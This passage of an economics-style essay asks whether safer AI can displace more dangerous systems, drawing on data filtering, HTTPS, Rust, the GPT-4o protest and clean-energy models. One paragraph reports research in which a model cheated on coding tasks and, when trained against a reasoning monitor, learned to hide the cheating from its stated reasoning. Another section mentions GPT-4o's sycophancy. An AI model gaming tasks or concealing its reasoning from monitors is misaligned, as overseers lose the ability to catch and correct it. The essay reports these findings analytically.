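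Anthropic also filtered the pretraining data of its own models. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the filter removed about a third of the accuracy above chance. Harmless abilities showed no significant drop. A stricter filter would remove more dangerous knowledge, but harmless abilities in chemistry and biology would be the first to decline.

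A finer filter reduces this side effect. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. For the same loss of medical ability, their models kept more ability in biology than models trained with document filtering. An unfiltered model could match the medical ability of their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) with one seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with about one thirtieth if that model had been trained with document filtering. The token-filtered model scored about as well as guessing on medical exams, slightly worse than an unfiltered model in biology, and no worse in other subjects. Most customers would hardly notice the difference, but a hospital would find the model worthless. An average over all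 subjects can therefore make the loss look small even when nearly all of it falls on a few customers.

Filtering training data is cheap for a company that is about to train a new model anyway, but very expensive for one that would have to retrain a finished model from the beginning. Two surveys from November 2026 that seem to disagree about the expense can therefore both be right. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences and reports no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls computing cost the main limitation of filtering and safety training.

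The experiments also don't show whether having less training text would hurt performance, because the researchers made up for the text they removed. O'Brien and colleagues trained on some of the remaining text more than once, and Chen and colleagues drew on a larger pool. A company that already uses all the good text it can find has no larger pool to draw on. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies filters that remove poor-quality text when data are scarce, and finds that using no filter can be best. Safety filters remove different material, so this is only a hint that discarding text could hurt performance more as computing power outgrows the supply of text.

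O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their models were weaker than other open models of similar size, and that standard tests could miss some effects of removing so much text. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when a search tool supplied it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the effect of such filtering on frontier models as an open research question. Companies probably know more than they publish. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biological material from the training data of an open-weight model. But Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, complained to the magazine that companies reveal very little about this stage of training.

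### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Moonshot has published a rare comparison for a very large model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, more than 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. During development, Moonshot noticed that the model was steadily getting better at breaking into software without being deliberately trained to. The company traced the skill to security material in the training text and security tasks in the later reinforcement learning (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It removed both and kept the general programming tasks. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*).

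Moonshot then tested the resulting model on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained without the removal succeeded on 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version on 81.0 per cent.

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had a failure rate of 66.7 per cent, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement since then. A likely reason is that much of the skill needed for hacking is ordinary programming skill. If so, removing the rest would damage the ability that most customers are buying.

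On a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent, against 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the removal left a competitive product. These scores do not measure the alignment tax, because they compare the model with its rivals rather than with its own unfiltered version. Some users probably lost something of value. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations find weaknesses in their own software, and a security team would have preferred the version that solved 90.5 per cent.

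The case also shows why a low alignment tax can be misleading. Moonshot's tax was low, but it achieved only a modest reduction in a dangerous skill. It still planned to publish the weights by 4 November, which would let anyone download a model that succeeds at four out of five of these attacks. A system that cost ten times as much but could not hack at all might be better for society, despite its much higher alignment tax.

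### Readable reasoning and readable models

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people and monitoring software a chance to notice bad intentions. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. The monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers heavily trained the monitored model to avoid being flagged, it learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

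To keep the reasoning honest, developers may have to give up that kind of training and some of the improvement it would bring. Baker and colleagues call this the monitorability tax. Another OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), describes a version of the tax in which developers use more computing instead of giving up performance. They can replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can match the larger one's performance, and its reasoning is easier to monitor, but its answers take more computing in total. The tax could rise sharply if someone found a much more efficient way for models to reason without words.

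Nearly all these measurements are of modified versions of today's models. They are of little use for predicting the price and performance of a new design, which could be higher or lower. Scientist AI has no published figures for either.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, comes closest to measuring how much extra computing a new design needs. Each unit in an ordinary neural network connects to many others, which makes it hard to trace how the network reaches an answer. Gao and colleagues trained small language models in which nearly all of these connections were zero. For simple tasks, they could then isolate the few units involved and explain what each one contributed. These models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. If price followed computing, Epoch AI's average rate would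 put them roughly 22 to 32 months behind. This was a first attempt, on models far too small to sell, and better engineering might greatly reduce the extra computing. It is still far more than the computing needed for a filter that uses less than 1 per cent of a training run.

### Can the tax be negative?

*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), by Cameron Berg and colleagues at the software company AE Studio, argues that safety work can raise capability, which would make the alignment tax negative. InstructGPT is the strongest evidence for this view. If a small model trained with human feedback is more useful than a model a hundred times its size trained without it, companies have a strong commercial reason to do the safety work.

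Rivals can use human feedback to train a model to follow instructions and skip the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. After 2022, the best of the less safe systems were also trained with human feedback. The alignment tax was negative only in comparison with GPT-3, which soon had few buyers.

Critics of such work add that it also speeds up the dangerous version. OpenAI used human feedback to build ChatGPT, whose release later in 2022 intensified competition among AI companies. Suppose a safety technique halves the cost of every system, safe or dangerous. A safer product that cost three times as much as its rival still does, so its lag is unchanged. By the conversion from cost to months, the dangerous version reaches each level of price and performance about three months sooner, which is a small loss for the strategy.

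This reply does not apply if developers can't get the gain without the safety. A company might keep its method secret for a while, or the features that make a design safe might also make it capable. Bengio hopes Scientist AI will have such an advantage. If he is right, and nobody can extract the advantage for use in an ordinary agent, the strong version of the strategy becomes realistic. The evidence so far is less encouraging, since developers could easily use human feedback without the safety it was meant to provide, and data filtering at best leaves a model's other capabilities unchanged.

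## When buyers choose the safer product

A safer product with a small alignment tax can still lose a sale if the buyer benefits little from the added safety. A self-interested buyer chooses the safer product when its extra price is less than the harm the buyer avoids by using it, regardless of how much harm it prevents to others.

Suppose the dangerous version costs 100 and the safer version costs 110. The safer one spares the buyer harm worth 5 and other people harm worth 50. The buyer would be paying an extra 10 to avoid harm worth only 5, so the buyer chooses the dangerous one. If the higher price reflects a real cost of production, that choice leaves society 45 worse off, because spending 10 more would have avoided harm worth 55.

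The buyer would switch if the safer product cost less than 105, or if a tax raised the price of the dangerous version by a little more than 5. That tax is only about a tenth of the harm to other people, so a small price change can sometimes be enough. But switching also takes time and effort, which can deter buyers more than the price does.

Buyers also have to believe that the product is safer. George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His main example was used cars, but the argument fits safety well. Suppose that buyers would pay 112 for a product they knew to be safe and 100 for an ordinary one, but half the products labelled safe are ordinary ones with a false label. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay about 106. If a safe product costs 110 to make, the honest makers lose money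 at that price and leave. The label is then worthless, and nobody will pay more than 100. The market fails to supply safety even though buyers want it for their own benefit and would pay its full cost.

Warranties, independent tests and reputation can help buyers choose the safer product. They work best when the safety property is easy to check, as it was in two recent changes in software.

### Encrypting the web

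HTTP, the original protocol for sending web pages, lets anyone who controls part of the network along the way read a page or alter it, for example by adding malicious software. HTTPS encrypts the connection and lets the browser check that it has reached the right site. The site's owner has to set up HTTPS, but visitors get most of the benefit.

A website owner who wants HTTPS needs a certificate, a file in which an organisation that browsers trust vouches for the site's identity. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 2015 the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering a single domain. Installing one often took an administrator more than an hour, and the work had to be repeated when the certificate expired. The encryption itself barely slowed a modern server, yet browsers still loaded 55 to 70 per cent of pages without HTTPS.

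A low price alone had not solved the problem. One company had offered free certificates for non-commercial sites since 2011, but it charged to cancel one that had become unsafe, and owners still had to install them by hand. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that opened to the public in December 2015, made certificates both free and automatic. A program on the server proves that it controls the domain, then obtains, installs and renews the certificate. Aas and colleagues, who built the service, argue that it needed both features, because a free service could not afford staff to check millions of requests, and automation makes little sense if every certificate requires a payment.

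About 200 hosting companies built Let's Encrypt into their products, so many site owners got encryption without having to choose it. By January 2019, the service had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names.

Meanwhile, Google was making unencrypted sites less attractive. By 2014 it had announced that HTTPS would be a factor in its search rankings, according to *Timeline of HTTPS adoption*. Browser makers also limited some new features, such as push notifications and automatic filling of credit card details, to encrypted sites (InfoQ, 2016). In 2017, Google's Chrome browser began marking unencrypted pages as "not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers. *Say "yes" to HTTPS* (Schechter, 2017) says that one purpose of the label was to motivate site owners. Chrome extended the label to all unencrypted pages in 2018 and began trying HTTPS first for addresses users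 typed in 2021, according to Decipher's *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing* (2025).

Websites adopted HTTPS quickly. Between 2016 and 2017, the number of the web's top 100 sites that used it by default rose from 37 to 71. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) report in *HTTPS by default* that the encrypted share of page loads in Chrome was 30 to 45 per cent in 2015 and 95 to 99 per cent around 2020, and has risen little since. Figures from Firefox are lower. ISRG (2025), the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, reports a rise from below 30 per cent to about 80 per cent worldwide in roughly five years, and close to 95 per cent in the United States.

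Data from Aas and colleagues suggest that the free certificates explain only part of this. By 2019, Let's Encrypt had more valid certificates in use than all its competitors combined, but it secured only 3.7 per cent of the new encrypted connections in a test version of Firefox. Its customers were mostly small sites. The popular sites that carry most traffic could easily afford $178, and they usually bought certificates elsewhere. Pressure from browsers and search engines more likely explains why those sites adopted encryption, though companies were also increasingly worried about surveillance and tampering. ISRG says in its annual report that it can't claim all the credit.

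18F (2017), a technology office within the US government, found that a White House policy had also raised HTTPS use among federal agencies from a clear minority to a clear majority, ahead of the private sector. The policy applied only to the government's own sites and was presumably easier to follow once certificates were free.

The small sites mattered for a different reason. Google could not treat unencrypted pages as abnormal while they were so common. In October 2026, Chrome began asking all its users for permission before opening an unencrypted connection to a public site. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that a label had been the strongest warning Chrome could give without spoiling browsing. People often overlooked the label, and it appeared only after their data had been exposed. By 2025, stronger warnings had become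 tolerable, and the typical user in a trial saw fewer than one a week.

The substitute came before the restriction, as the strategy predicts for AI. The default warning arrived almost eleven years after Let's Encrypt opened, and users can still click through it or switch it off.

Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. Millions of networks use the same private addresses, so no outside body can certify who owns one. Thompson and colleagues found that excluding these addresses raises the encrypted share on Linux computers from 84 to nearly 97 per cent. Some of the other unencrypted traffic goes to companies that could have switched without much difficulty but had never got round to it.

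### Safer programming languages

Programs written in the older languages C and C++ can mistakenly read or write outside the memory set aside for them, which attackers can exploit to steal data or take control of a device. Memory-safe languages, including Rust, Java and Kotlin, prevent most of these mistakes automatically. Rust also gives programmers about as much control over the machine as C++ does, so it can replace C++ in the parts of an operating system where Java cannot.

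Google began moving new work on Android to memory-safe languages around 2019. That year, memory errors caused 76 per cent of Android's security flaws. Google (2024) reported that the share had fallen to 24 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent across the industry. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Android's share fell below 20 per cent in 2025. The number of memory flaws also fell, apart from a slight rise in 2023, so the share did not fall simply because other kinds of flaw became more common.

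The surprising part is that most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Google's explanation is that flaws are concentrated in new code, because people gradually find and fix those in old code. If flaws last 2.5 years on average, the share still present after *t* years is:

e<sup>−*t*/2.5</sup>

Five-year-old code has roughly 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code, or 3.4 times fewer if flaws last as long as a study of open-source software found. Google simulated a growing body of code in which programmers moved to safe languages over ten years. The total number of memory flaws fell sharply, even though the amount of unsafe code kept growing for a time.

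Rewriting the old code would therefore have cost a great deal and removed relatively few flaws. Google decided to leave most of it alone and spend money on making the old and new languages work together, including a $1 million grant to the Rust Foundation.

That decision looks somewhat riskier now. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems, browsers and other software. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Old code has fewer flaws per line because people have already found many of them. If AI makes the rest easy to find, defenders can repair them faster, but attackers no longer need to concentrate on recent changes.

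### Why the safe language became the cheap one

Rust would have spread slowly if safety had been its only advantage. Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size by Android programmers, many of whom work in both languages. The Rust changes needed about 20 per cent fewer revisions and spent about 25 per cent less time in review. Programmers had to withdraw faulty Rust changes about a quarter as often as faulty C++ changes, among those of medium and large size. In the first nine months of 2025, Google's own programmers added slightly more net lines of Rust than C++ to Android.

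Teams choose which language to use and may pick Rust for work that suits it, so these comparisons are not a controlled experiment. But Rust could plausibly account for the differences, because its tools reject many mistakes before another person reviews the code, and mistakes caught early take less work to fix. Google had also spent years on the alternative, which meant emergency repairs, automated searches for flaws and defences that slowed its products down.

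The difference in safety is much larger than the difference in speed. Vander Stoep estimates 0.2 memory flaws per million lines of Rust, against about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The Rust estimate rests on a single flaw in five million lines, which programmers caught before release. That is very little evidence, and people have had less time to find flaws in the newer code. But even if the true rate were five times higher, Rust would have about a thousandth as many memory flaws per line as C and C++.

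In terms of the choice rule, the safer language had a negative extra price for Google once its programmers had learned it. Google also bore more of the harm than an ordinary software company would, because it had to repair Android's flaws and they affected its reputation. Phone owners benefited without having to know what a memory error is.

### Platform owners in place of regulators

Google did several things in these two cases that a regulator might have done. It set defaults, published adoption figures, helped pay for the substitute and made the old product harder to keep using, in steps it announced in advance. It could do this because it controlled Chrome and Android. A site owner who ignored Chrome's warnings risked losing visitors, and a programmer working on Android had to follow the project's practices.

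The browser also solved the problem of hidden quality, because it can instantly detect whether a connection is encrypted, and a website can't fake this by displaying a badge. No comparable test exists for the more serious dangers of AI. A cloud provider or an app store could refuse to host unsafe agents, but it would first need a way to detect hidden goals. But a platform could probably enforce a rule today about a narrower property, such as whether an agent keeps an unaltered record of its actions.

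Another difference is that encryption did not take away anything users wanted, since visitors to an encrypted site saw the same page. A safer AI system may behave differently in ways its customers notice and dislike.

### The protest over GPT-4o

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 and removed most users' access to its predecessor, GPT-4o. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Critics had called GPT-4o dangerously sycophantic, agreeing with users whatever the consequences, and several lawsuits over deaths mention the model (Small 2026). The episode is an imperfect test of demand for safety because OpenAI presented GPT-5 mainly as more advanced.

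*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from nine days in August. About 27 per cent expressed an emotional attachment to the model, often describing it as a companion. About 13 per cent described depending on it for work. Some users had spent months learning its habits and building their routines around them, so switching even to a better model would have taken effort. Many objected above all to having no choice, and one wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter".

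The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people content with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. Lai's numbers therefore describe the protesters rather than ChatGPT's customers in general. A larger analysis, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), classified roughly 57,000 posts. About 30 per cent were about people's experiences with GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI, and nearly 10 per cent were about users' rights and AI governance.

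Naito (2025) argues in *The GPT-4o Shock* that once people become attached to a model, changing it for safety becomes harder commercially and politically, so companies and regulators should act before the attachment forms. Naito read 150 posts from the first two days and found expressions of attachment in 78 per cent of those in Japanese and 38 per cent of those in English. The sample is small and came from a search for reactions to GPT-4o's withdrawal. The general point is still persuasive, because attachment makes switching harder and grows for as long as the old product stays on sale.

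*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that research on companion apps supports the view that the protest was grief over a lost relationship rather than a considered judgement about capability. That probably describes many of the protesters, but it fits those who had lost a working tool less well.

OpenAI's next attempt to remove GPT-4o succeeded. In January 2026, it announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026), and it did so despite a petition with more than 21,000 signatures. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure somewhat understates the model's appeal, since most users had no access to it. Some of those with access tried to build their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

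Six months of overlap and changes to the replacement seem to have made the difference. OpenAI had made its newer models warmer and let users adjust their tone. It also promised fewer unnecessary refusals and less preaching. Customers had therefore got the new product changed to be partly like the old one. This is harmless if they wanted friendliness, but less so if they missed a model that always agreed with them. Customers have trouble noticing the harm when a model flatters them, which makes sycophancy an especially awkward case of hidden quality.

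Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, imposed a much blunter restriction. In October 2025, after lawsuits over the deaths of young users, it announced that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. A year later, it announced its bankruptcy, as Futurism (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The restriction may have contributed, but so may legal costs and competition from general chatbots, and the lawsuits could have led to both the restriction and the bankruptcy. If the restriction contributed, the company lost customers by protecting them, but if the lawsuits did, the case is evidence that selling a dangerous product can ruin a company.

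### What business customers ask for

Businesses are less likely to grow fond of a model, but they have not made preventing large-scale harm a leading reason to buy one. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025 and found that security and cost were gaining importance relative to accuracy and reliability. Security here mostly means keeping the company's own data private, which benefits the buyer, as do accuracy and reliability.

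Another investor, Menlo Ventures, surveyed 150 technical leaders the same year. It found that 11 per cent had changed their AI supplier in the past year, while 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Performance was a stronger reason to change than price. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which did well in the survey, and the market has changed a lot since 2025. But if the pattern holds, a laboratory that already has customers could move many of them to a safer design by releasing it as the next version. A new company, such as a commercial offshoot of LawZero, would find it much harder to get customers to switch.

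Insurance could give businesses more reason to choose safer AI. A company that is liable for damage its AI does to others has to pay for some of that harm, and an insurer can charge it less if it uses a safer system. So far, insurers have mostly moved toward excluding AI losses instead. In late 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude them from ordinary business policies, and Verisk, which writes the industry's standard policy wording, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI.

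When an insurer excludes AI losses from a policy, the business has some reason for caution because it must bear those losses itself. But an exclusion that covers all AI doesn't reward the business for choosing a safer system. To charge less for safer systems, insurers would need good evidence about which ones cause fewer losses, and nobody has that evidence for rare catastrophes. Liability also can't make a company pay more than it has, so it would cover only part of the harm from a disaster large enough to bankrupt the company responsible.

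In February 2026, the US Defense Department demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department labelled it a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic challenged the supply-chain label in court.

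The restrictions protected third parties, and the buyer saw them only as a loss. The choice rule predicts a refusal in such a case, though this buyer could also punish the seller. Some consumers reacted the other way, and Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, which suggests that some people care about harm to others when they choose an AI product. But the app was free to download, so the downloads are weak evidence of whether people would pay 110 for a safer product when the alternative costs 100. OpenAI also said that its agreement ruled out the same two kinds of use. Critics doubted how firmly it did so, but the company evidently thought the restrictions were worth mentioning.

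### A race to the top

Anthropic has a theory of how such pressure could improve the whole industry, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a race to the top. In this theory, a company that takes safety seriously builds some of the best models and shows that its precautions do not prevent commercial success. Customers, employees and governments then ask its rivals why they do not take the same precautions. The rivals copy them, the first company loses its advantage and has to find something better, and standards rise. The company has to be at the frontier because few people would care how the maker of a mediocre model behaves.

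The best evidence for this is the spread of safety frameworks, documents in which a company says what dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic's example probably helped, but governments were also asking for such policies at the time, and Britain held the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023. Some of the later frameworks might have been published without Anthropic's example, just as some large websites would have adopted encryption without Let's Encrypt.

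More recent evidence shows that a company can use strong safeguards and still lead in general performance. In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos 5.2 is for approved organisations in those fields. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Fable first at its highest setting. Offering a separate version to approved customers also lets Anthropic keep some of the buyers who need the restricted capabilities.

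But this does not show that customers wanted the safeguards. The ranking measures what models can do, and Fable might have led it because Anthropic had better researchers or more computing power. Fable is also a frontier agent with safeguards that restrict what people can do with it, rather than a system that is safe by design. Copying those safeguards would make rivals' products harder to misuse but would not replace the dangerous version.

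Competition can also lower safety standards. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to hold back more capable models if adequate protections were not ready, partly because stopping alone would achieve little while others continued. Both decisions are understandable for a single company, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the most careful company sets the standard for the others.

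Critics' main objection is that another strong competitor speeds up the race. Each leading model gives the other laboratories a reason to hurry, attracts more investment and shows what is possible. Anthropic once acted on this worry. It had trained the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but used it for research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Defenders can take this as proof that holding back only lets someone else take the lead. Critics can reply that Anthropic has since competed at full speed for years, and that its rivals would face less pressure if it had not.

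Neither side can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had stayed out, but the choice rule suggests which precautions a race to the top could spread. Rivals will copy precautions that customers value, such as reliability, and those that cost almost nothing. They have much less reason to copy an expensive precaution that mainly protects people other than the customer, unless their staff insist on it or they expect a law to require it soon. For a safer design with a substantial alignment tax, Anthropic's example would therefore matter mostly to legislators, who could point to a successful company that already met the standard.

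## Whether the safer product replaces the dangerous one or adds to it

A safer product can win many customers without reducing use of the dangerous version. Some buyers would otherwise have bought nothing, and others may use both. Market share therefore doesn't show whether harm has fallen, because total harm depends on how much people use the dangerous version.

Suppose people use 100 units of the dangerous version and none of the safer one. A company then sells 100 units of the safer product at a displacement rate of 0.1, so its sales remove 10 dangerous units. If rising demand would have added 50 dangerous units anyway, their number still grows by 40. The dangerous version's market share has fallen from 100 to 58 per cent, but the harm has risen by 40 per cent. In general:

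change in dangerous units = growth without the safer product − (displacement rate × safer units sold)

To keep the number at 100, the company would need a displacement rate of 0.5, or five times the sales at the old rate.

Growth in total use could be very large for AI. If total use tripled every year and a safer system took half the market in the first year, use of the dangerous version would still rise by 50 per cent. After the second year, the safer system would need eight-ninths of the market to bring dangerous use back to its original level.

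The displacement rate is hard to measure because it depends on what would have happened without the safer product. Energy offers the most evidence, since solar and wind power do much the same job as coal and gas with far less harm to the climate.

### A model of clean and dirty technology

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, built a model of an economy that can use a clean input, a dirty one or both. Total output Y depends on the amounts of the clean input, Y<sub>c</sub>, and the dirty input, Y<sub>d</sub>:

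Y = (Y<sub>c</sub><sup>(ε−1)/ε</sup> + Y<sub>d</sub><sup>(ε−1)/ε</sup>)<sup>ε/(ε−1)</sup>

The important number is the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If the price of the clean input halves relative to the dirty one, the ratio of clean to dirty use rises by a factor of 2<sup>ε</sup>. The two inputs are substitutes if ε is above 1 and complements, like cars and tyres, if it is below 1, in which case the economy needs both.

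Workers produce each input with machines, and scientists choose which kind of machine to improve. They go where they expect the most profit. The expected profit from clean research, divided by that from dirty research, is:

(η<sub>c</sub>/η<sub>d</sub>) × (p<sub>c</sub>/p<sub>d</sub>)<sup>1/(1−α)</sup> × (L<sub>c</sub>/L<sub>d</sub>) × (A<sub>c</sub>/A<sub>d</sub>)

Here η is the chance that a research project succeeds, p is the price of the input, L is the number of workers using the machines and A is the quality of the existing technology. The constant α is the share of income that goes to machines, about a third. Prices favour research on the backward technology, because its product is scarcer and sells for more. Market size and the quality of existing machines favour research on the advanced technology, because an improvement there has more users and builds on a better machine.

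When the inputs are substitutes, scientists profit more from working on the more advanced technology. With an elasticity of 3, a technology twice as good as its rival offers them roughly 2.5 times the profit. If the dirty technology starts well ahead, all research therefore goes into it and its lead keeps growing. In the basic version of the model, where the dirty input never runs out, this always ends in environmental disaster.

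A subsidy for clean research can reverse the process. Once the clean technology is far enough ahead, scientists prefer to work on it and the government can end the subsidy. But in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, use of the dirty input falls only if the elasticity is above 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 when α is a third. The table applies the model's formulas to an economy where all research has moved to the clean technology and improves it by 2 per cent a year.

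| Elasticity | Rise in the ratio of clean to dirty use if the clean input's relative price halves | Long-run change in dirty production | Government support needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.3 times | +0.4% a year | Permanent |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | None | Temporary |
| 3 | 8 times | −2% a year | Temporary |
| 10 | 1,024 times | −11% a year | Temporary |

The top row is a problem for the strategy. The safer technology is better, receives all the research and gains market share, but people still use slightly more of the dangerous version every year. This happens because better clean technology makes the whole economy richer, and richer people buy more of everything they cannot easily replace. Preventing disaster then requires a permanent policy against the dirty input. If the two inputs are complements, preventing disaster requires the economy to stop growing.

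Even a temporary policy may have to last a long time. In a simulation with an elasticity of substitution of 10, the clean input made up 90 per cent of production within 30 years. With an elasticity of 3, reaching that share took more than 100 years, even though research switched to clean technology immediately. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend combining a research subsidy with a tax on the dirty input, because a tax high enough to redirect research by itself would do needless economic damage.

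Delaying the change means losing more growth, because the dirty technology keeps improving. By their formula, again with an elasticity of 3 and progress of 2 per cent a year, an economy whose dirty technology is twice as good as its clean one needs about three years of clean research to grow as much as it ordinarily would in one. If the dirty technology is five times as good, the economy needs about eight years.

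### How easily safer AI could replace agents

The model's account of research fits AI well. Companies assign their best people to general agents because these have the most customers, and each new agent builds on the last. But the basic model assumes that progress in one technology doesn't help the other. Scientist AI is meant to benefit from progress in ordinary AI, which would make it much easier for Scientist AI to catch up.

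How easily a safer system could replace a dangerous one would vary from job to job. It would probably be easy for summarising documents or answering questions, where a business could send the same request to a different model and get a similar answer. It is hard where customers are paying for autonomy, because a system that only gives advice can't do the work for them, however cheap it is.

A guardrail is a complement to agents, since anyone who buys one keeps using an agent. If better guardrails led companies to run more agents, the displacement rate would be negative. Total harm could still fall, since each agent would be less dangerous, but it would take longer to reach the point where few people need agents and the strategy would ban them.

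One could estimate the elasticity from how customers respond to price changes. If the safer system became 10 per cent cheaper relative to its rival and its use relative to the rival's rose by 37 per cent, the elasticity would be 3. A rise of only 13 per cent would mean an elasticity of about 1.2, below the threshold. The estimate would require usage data from several companies, and a short trial would understate the long-run figure because businesses are slow to change suppliers.

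The elasticity can also change as the safer product spreads. Wiskich (2019) extended the model to include the difficulty of fitting wind and solar into an electricity grid, which grows with their share and makes clean power a worse substitute. Safer AI might have the same problem, taking over the easy jobs first and leaving agents with the ones it does badly. *Firm Heterogeneity, Industry Dynamics and Climate Policy* (Jo and Karydas, 2024) describes an opposite effect, in which climate policy drives the least flexible firms out of business and the remaining firms can switch more easily. A rule against the dangerous version could therefore raise the displacement rate.

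### York's estimate

The sociologist Richard York tried to measure displacement directly in *Do alternative energy sources displace fossil fuels?* (2012). He used data from about 130 countries between 1960 and 2009 to test whether a country used less fossil energy per person when it had more energy from other sources, after allowing for its income. He also allowed for fixed differences between countries, such as geography, and for changes that affected all countries at once, such as world energy prices. In some versions he added urbanisation, manufacturing and the age of the population.

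York found that each unit of non-fossil energy displaced 0.13 to 0.22 units of fossil energy. For electricity alone, the figure was 0.08 to 0.09. At the lower end, a country had to generate nearly 13 kilowatt hours of non-fossil electricity to displace one generated from fossil fuels. The displacement rate did not differ significantly between decades or between richer and poorer countries.

Nuclear power had the highest displacement rate, at 0.16 to 0.22. Hydropower's was about 0.09 or 0.10, perhaps because governments also build dams for irrigation and flood control. York found no displacement from other renewables, including wind and solar, but warned against reading much into this because they made up less than 4 per cent of the world's non-fossil energy.

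York's explanation was that existing infrastructure and the fossil-fuel industry's political power keep countries using fossil fuels. He concluded that suppressing these fuels directly, for example with a carbon tax, would probably work much better than just adding alternatives. A newer study, *Where are Fossil Fuels Displaced by Alternatives?*, covers 146 countries up to 2021 and also finds only partial displacement. The displacement rate was higher in middle-ranking economies than in the richest ones.

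The main weakness of York's method is that it may not fully account for demand. Suppose two countries have the same income, but people in one start buying air conditioners. That country needs more electricity and may build both dams and coal plants. Its fossil and non-fossil generation then rise together, so the dams seem to have displaced nothing, even if the country would have built twice as many coal plants without them. This would make York's rates too low. His controls remove some of the problem, but income and urbanisation are crude measures of how much electricity people want.

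Recent figures suggest that York's rate for electricity cannot describe the present. *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), from the energy think tank Ember, reports that low-carbon generation grew by 887 terawatt hours in 2025 (a terawatt hour is a billion kilowatt hours), while demand grew by 849 and fossil generation fell by 38. If each terawatt hour of new clean power had displaced only 0.089 terawatt hours of fossil power, as York's rate implies, then without the new clean power fossil generation would have risen by 41 terawatt hours, and demand would have grown by 41 instead of 849. About 95 per cent of the growth in demand would therefore have happened only because the new clean power was available. That is very hard to believe, because people were buying electric cars and companies were building data centres for reasons that had little to do with the growth of clean power.

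The true displacement rate for new clean electricity is therefore probably much closer to 1 than to 0.1, though cheap solar power must have created some new demand. York's estimate is still a useful warning that displacement can be weak for decades.

### What has happened to fossil fuels

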